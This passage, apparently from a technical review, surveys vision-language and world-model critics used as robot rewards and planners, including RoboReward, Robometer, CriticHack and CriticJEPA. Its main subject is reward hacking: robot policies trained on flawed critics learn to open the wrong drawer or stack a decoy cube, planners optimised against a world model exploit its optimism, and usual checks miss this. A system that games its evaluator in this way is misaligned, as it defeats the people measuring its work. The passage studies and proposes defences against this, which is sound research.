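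General models are still improving at following a task as it happens. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 processes live video and can find the moment when an event occurs, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of about one second (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, July 2026). It correctly identified which fifth of a task a frame belonged to 57.4 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing.

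Such a critic may be good enough for a robot that tidies a table, because an image can show whether a cup is in the sink or still on the table. For a robot that plugs in cables, the image may not contain the information needed to judge success. Guan and colleagues suggest also giving the critic other readings, such as those from depth cameras, microphones or the robot's own sensors. A force sensor in the gripper could detect whether the plug has met resistance, which even a better vision-language model would still have to guess from the picture.

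## Critics as training rewards, and plans optimized against them

When a robot uses a critic to choose among movements, as Sudhakar and colleagues' robot did, a wrong score spoils only that choice, because the robot's policy stays the same. Training on the critic's scores changes the policy. In *reinforcement learning*, a robot attempts a task many times and receives a number, the *reward*, for each attempt. A training program then adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. If the critic that supplies the reward overrates some kind of mistake, training makes the robot more likely to repeat that mistake.

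An exact checker such as VAL avoids this problem if its description of the task is right, but nobody has such a checker for folding a cloth. People can judge the attempts instead, but a single training run can involve thousands of attempts. Vision-language models are attractive as reward models because they need only images and a sentence describing the task.

### Similarity between an image and a sentence

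Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used a very simple critic of this kind. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors (lists of numbers). CLIP is trained so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector. To train a simulated humanoid to kneel, the researchers wrote "a humanoid robot kneeling" and rewarded the policy for images whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to that phrase's vector.

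The reward is the cosine of the angle between the goal sentence's vector, $\mathbf{g}$, and the current image's vector, $\mathbf{s}$. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, so the cosine is their dot product, $\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{s}$, which is 1 when they point the same way.

This score also reacts to things that have nothing to do with kneeling, such as the color of the floor. To reduce that effect, Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", with vector $\mathbf{b}$. If $L$ is the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, the adjusted reward is

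$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line closest to $\mathbf{s}$. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine again. With $\alpha = 1$, only the position along the line counts, so an image scores well for looking less like a humanoid in general and more like one that is kneeling. Values in between mostly worked better than either extreme, but the main humanoid results used the plain cosine.

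The humanoid succeeded in all 100 recorded attempts at each of five poses: kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. One of the paper's authors judged the attempts, counting one as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half of the time. Of the other three poses, it put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of attempts and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

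The humanoid learned to kneel in 36 percent of attempts with the simulator's original graphics, 91 percent with more realistic textures, and 100 percent when the camera was also better positioned.

The size of the critic mattered even more. Policies trained with three smaller versions of CLIP never kneeled, while training with the largest version produced a 100 percent success rate. The rewards' agreement with human labels improved gradually as the models got larger, so a reward model can improve steadily without visibly changing the robot's behavior until it is good enough to learn from.

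Rocamonde and colleagues describe large models as robust reward models, but they left to future work whether the models stay robust when a policy is optimized hard against them. Their humanoid was also alone in its scene, so it had few ways to earn a high score without adopting the target pose.

### Rewards from comparisons

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, asked a vision-language model for comparisons instead of scores. The model, Gemini Pro or GPT-4V, looks at two images from the robot's attempts and describes how well each one meets the goal. It then picks the better image or reports no clear difference. A small network learns from these choices to give each image a reward $r$, so that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 2 is

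$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

Rewards of 2 and 1, for example, correspond to a 73 percent chance of preferring the first image. While the policy trains on this reward, the vision-language model compares new images from the policy's attempts, and the network's rewards are updated.

On seven simulated tasks, including folding a cloth and passing a glass of water, rewards learned from a vision-language model's comparisons of images produced better policies than rewards based on image-text similarity. They also beat rewards learned by asking the same model to score each image from 0 to 1. A comparison can show which of two poor attempts came closer, but when the model scored images from a drawer-opening task, it gave most of them a 0, so the reward network learned to give every image a 0.

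The model chose correctly more often than wrongly on every task, but it was less accurate when the two images showed similar progress. In one task, sweeping a cube into a hole, its comparisons led to a better policy than comparisons based on the simulator's hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the hand-written reward also gave the robot credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

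### RoboReward and Robometer

RL-VLM-F has to learn a new reward for every task. Two projects from 2026 instead trained reward models meant to work for many tasks and robots without further training.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to watch a robot's whole attempt at a task and score it from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a complete failure at "clean the pot" and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the robot finished. With real failures from another collection, this gave 45,072 training examples.

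To test the models, Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 attempts with marks that people had checked. The larger model was off by 0.67 marks on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialized for robots. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, wanted to learn from real failures on a larger scale. Judging how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment is hard, especially if the robot picks something up and drops it, but it is easy to say that a successful attempt at the same task was better. They therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly on comparisons, using over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robots. Some pairs contrasted a success with a failure, some two different tasks,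 and some a video with a version in which part of the action ran backwards.

For each video frame, Robometer estimates the task's progress and the probability that the robot has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which shows the better attempt. On recordings from laboratories outside its training data, it picked the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5 percent of the time. When the videos showed different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini, comparing only the last frames as in RL-VLM-F, was right 55.5 and 65.1 percent of the time.

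Robometer also ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts better than RoboReward did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Some of this lead came from the training data, since a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data scored 0.55. That version's average error on RoboRewardBench was 0.75 marks, between those of the smaller and larger RoboReward models.

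Both models also worked as rewards on real robots:

| Task | Before training | Trained on RoboReward | Trained on another reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | 75% with human judgments; 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
| Pull out a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% with human judgments; 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
| Put a bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% with Robometer |
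| Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | 20% | 70% with Robometer |

The first two rows come from Lee and colleagues and the last two from Liang and colleagues. Each figure is based on 20 test attempts. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of the policies trained with it. They concluded that this accuracy is a meaningful guide to how useful a reward model will be.

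Liang and colleagues found in their experiments that RoboReward often gave the highest mark when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. They presented Robometer as more reliable in this respect, and its training on mismatched tasks and instructions was meant to help. But videos of different tasks often differ in the action as well as the object, so 97.6 percent accuracy on such pairs doesn't guarantee that a model can tell one drawer from another.

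### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested this in *CriticHack* (October 2026). A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimeters open. The researchers counted a failed attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further out.

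The policy had first learned from demonstrations. It then trained on 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 in all, with Robometer's estimate of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. For comparison, the same policy also trained on the simulator's own record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers repeated each kind of training three to five times and tested every resulting policy from the same 512 starting points. Before training, 17.2 percent of attempts succeeded and 14.1 percent opened the wrong drawer. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

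| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, used as its developers recommend | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase in the last row could easily be chance. With Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose in all five training runs and again in three further runs. Only the reward differed between these runs and the ones trained on the true opening, so the reward must have caused the rise in these failures.

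The Robometer policy's success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent, but by the end of training the robot opened the wrong drawer in a quarter of its attempts. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have missed the wrong drawers. This resembles Wentworth's worry, in the dispute with Christiano over hidden flaws, that people who delegate work get faults where they don't know to look.

Robometer's recommended setup adds a reward for progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In related drawer experiments, 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73 percent of real successes.

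### Why the usual checks passed

Before training on a reward model, researchers usually check that it separates successes from failures. A common measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0.5 for one that guesses. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the untrained policy's 512 attempts, but it fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing, when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures.

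The overall figure is an average over both kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer. In most of the other 352, the robot had made little progress. Robometer easily told those apart from successes, with an AUROC of 0.914, so the total is

$$\tfrac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \tfrac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. With a second starting policy on a different drawer layout, successes outscored wrong-drawer failures only 37 percent of the time, but the overall AUROC was still 0.813.

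Robometer's scores seem to reflect whether a drawer has opened, but not whether it is the drawer named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

Success also rose during training, which is the other common check. Training on the second starting policy shows how successes and wrong-drawer failures could rise together. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had previously ended in some other failure became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Other failures fell from about 60 to 48 percent of attempts, and Robometer scored the two outcomes that replaced them much higher. Before training, its average score was 0.63 for successes, 0.70 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.34 for all attempts.

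This also limits what the 0.83 correlation in the RoboReward study can show. Lee and colleagues measured training results by success rate, which doesn't distinguish a robot that stops short from one that opens the wrong drawer.

### How training changes the share of each outcome

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a standard result about reinforcement learning. Training programs often limit how far a policy may move from its starting point, so that it doesn't lose what it already knows. An idealized version gives the policy its average reward minus a penalty for the distance it has moved. If outcome $i$ has share $p_i$ before training, share $q_i$ afterwards and reward $r_i$, training maximizes

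$$\sum_i q_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The second sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero if the shares haven't changed and grows as they move away from their original values. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even when moving further would increase the reward.

To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each $q_i$, with the condition that the shares add up to 1. This gives $r_i - \beta \ln(q_i/p_i) = \text{constant}$, with the same constant for every outcome. Solving for $q_i$ gives

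$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

In words, training multiplies each outcome's share by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

Take the real shares before training and, for illustration, rewards of 0.8 for a success, 0.75 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.3 for any other failure. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, $e^{1.5} = 4.48$ and $e^{0.6} = 1.82$. The table also shows a smaller $\beta$, and a reward that treats the wrong drawer like any other failure:

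| | Before training | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$, wrong drawer earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 31.1% | 65.6% | 36.1% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 23.1% | 32.6% | 10.9% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 45.8% | 1.8% | 53.0% |

Wrong-drawer failures increase even though they earn less than successes. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common whenever its reward is above the average, which is 0.45 here. The many failures that earn 0.3 keep the average low, so opening the wrong drawer earns more than average. Robometer's real scores followed the same pattern, averaging 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

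The calculation ignores differences in score between attempts with the same outcome. Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring attempts matter most. In a related experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed settings of the policy's random input, which made it easy to concentrate on the highest-scoring ones. In one such run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. The damage from milder training is harder to notice because it happens while the success rate is still rising.

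The formula also assumes that training only makes existing behavior more or less common. Real training can teach a policy new movements, so Luo and colleagues use the formula mainly to predict which outcomes will become more common, and less to predict by how much.

### Predictions on a second task

The prediction can be made before training because it needs only attempts by the untrained policy. Luo and colleagues did this for a robot that had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The untrained policy picked a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy was the alternative to stacking the red cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between the rewards for those two outcomes, leaving out other failures.

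Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube that was. With a near-red decoy, this bias favored the decoy only when it stood in the second position. Robometer distinguished a blue decoy from the red cube more easily than a near-red one, so training with decoys of both colors should favor the correct cube.

| Position of the right cube | Decoy | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
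|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | More | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. The robot ended up stacking the right cube in 88 percent of attempts in the second row and 84 percent in the third. A researcher who tested only the second placement would have concluded that Robometer was an excellent reward for this task, but swapping the two cubes was enough to make it fail.

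Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check to run before training. They run the untrained policy on the task a few hundred times, label the outcomes and score every attempt. If wrong-object failures score above the outcomes they compete with, training will probably make those failures more common. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their main studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.

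Someone has to think of the wrong-object category first, though. Checking whether the robot used the wrong drawer won't detect that it closed the drawer too hard.

### The trial on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm, without further training, for 120 attempts per condition:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
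| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the repaired reward, described below | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled the share of wrong-drawer failures. The 14-point difference from the policy trained on the true opening is uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 25 points, but it agrees with the simulation. All three trained policies had similar success rates, so the success rate alone would not have shown which one to avoid.

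### Putting the other objects back

The wrong-drawer failures scored high because a drawer had visibly moved. To fix the reward, Luo and colleagues had the simulator return every object the instruction doesn't name to its original position and redraw the images, which Robometer then scored. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the edited images show that drawer closed, and the robot seems to have achieved nothing.

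With this reward, the average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true opening. In the cube placement that had gone wrong before, decoy stacks fell from 20 percent to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. Redrawing the images without moving the objects back did not help.

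A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers and lost their reward too. Training more gently only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object. A researcher can often write a direct test of success there, and on the drawer task, using that test as the reward worked just as well. The repair is therefore most useful when success is hard to define but unwanted changes are easy to undo. It also depends on the wording of the instruction. "Clear the table" doesn't mention the cups, so the simulator would put them all back and erase the robot's work.

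Another option is a critic trained on labeled outcomes of the task. Luo and colleagues started from the second policy and multiplied Robometer's score by the output of such a critic. Success rose by 15.5 points, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. The task-specific critic alone did equally well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

Even when a program can detect that a task is finished, a visual critic can speed up learning by rewarding partial progress. Alakuijala and colleagues added their critic's score to a reward for completing the task and compared policies on 25 simulated tasks, at the point in training by which training with a hand-written reward would have solved each one. The average success rate was 58 percent with the completion reward alone, 63 percent with a critic trained only on videos of other robots, and 78 percent with a critic trained on videos of the same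 tasks. The completion reward still encourages the right result, but it doesn't cancel the points that a critic gives for moving the wrong object.

### Plans optimized against a world model

A plan can also exploit a critic without any policy training. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) showed this using a world model rather than a language model as the critic. The critic scores a sequence of actions by how far the predicted result is from the goal. In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a place in a maze that it knew only from an image.

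An existing planner for this robot starts with random plans and improves them by *gradient descent*. It calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted distance to the goal, adjusts all the actions slightly to reduce that distance, and repeats this up to 90 times. Liu and colleagues carried out plans from different stages of this process, always starting from the same saved situation, and measured the robot's actual final distance from its goal. Distances are in the units of the model's internal description of images.

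During the first 10 updates, the real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0, then hardly changed, at 22.8 after 30 updates and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, so most of the later updates improved the score but not the plan. The gap between the predicted and real distances, which Liu and colleagues call optimism, grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

They then tested how well the world model could rank eight plans from each of three sources:

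| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real order | Best plan identified | Real distance of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A network that proposes plans for the current goal | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient descent against the world model | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

The world model ranked recorded and proposed plans usefully, but it ranked plans optimized against it no better than chance. Choosing at random would identify the best of eight plans 12.5 percent of the time.

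The correlation of −0.03 may exaggerate the problem. Each of the eight optimized plans was selected by a search that began with 100 candidates, so they may have been similar in quality, and similar plans are hard for any critic to rank. The optimism figures, which don't have this weakness, show that the model's predictions were far too favorable for the optimized plans and only slightly too favorable for the others.

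Accurate ranking isn't enough either. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but the plan it chose from them ended furthest from the goal, because those actions had not been aimed at that goal.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference between ranking and optimizing by splitting the predicted distance of a plan $a$ into two parts:

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a),$$

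where $\epsilon(a)$ is the optimism. If two plans have true distances of 20 and 25 and the model is too optimistic by 2 about both, it predicts 18 and 23, and the order is still right. Gradient descent, however, can lower the prediction either by reducing the true distance or by increasing the optimism. It might turn the worse plan into one with a true distance of 26 and an optimism of 15. The model then predicts 11 and prefers it to the plan that is really better.

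The CriticJEPA planner therefore uses the world model mainly to choose among plans. A separate network, trained on recorded movements, proposes plans that lead toward the goal, and the world model selects one. With 100 proposals and no gradient descent, the chosen plan ended an average of 20.2 from the goal, closer than the older planner came at any measured stage. An optional version makes a few gradient updates but penalizes moving away from the original proposal. This penalty plays the same role as the $\beta$ penalty in reinforcement learning.

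A critic that judges ordinary plans well can thus be useless at judging plans that were selected or adjusted to score well. The errors in the two studies also take different tests to find. Robometer already overrated wrong-drawer failures before any training, so a researcher could find the problem by scoring the untrained policy's attempts. The world model judged ordinary plans fairly well, and its large errors appeared only in plans optimized to score well. To find errors like that, a developer has to run the optimizer, carry out some of the plans it produces, and compare the results with the critic's scores.
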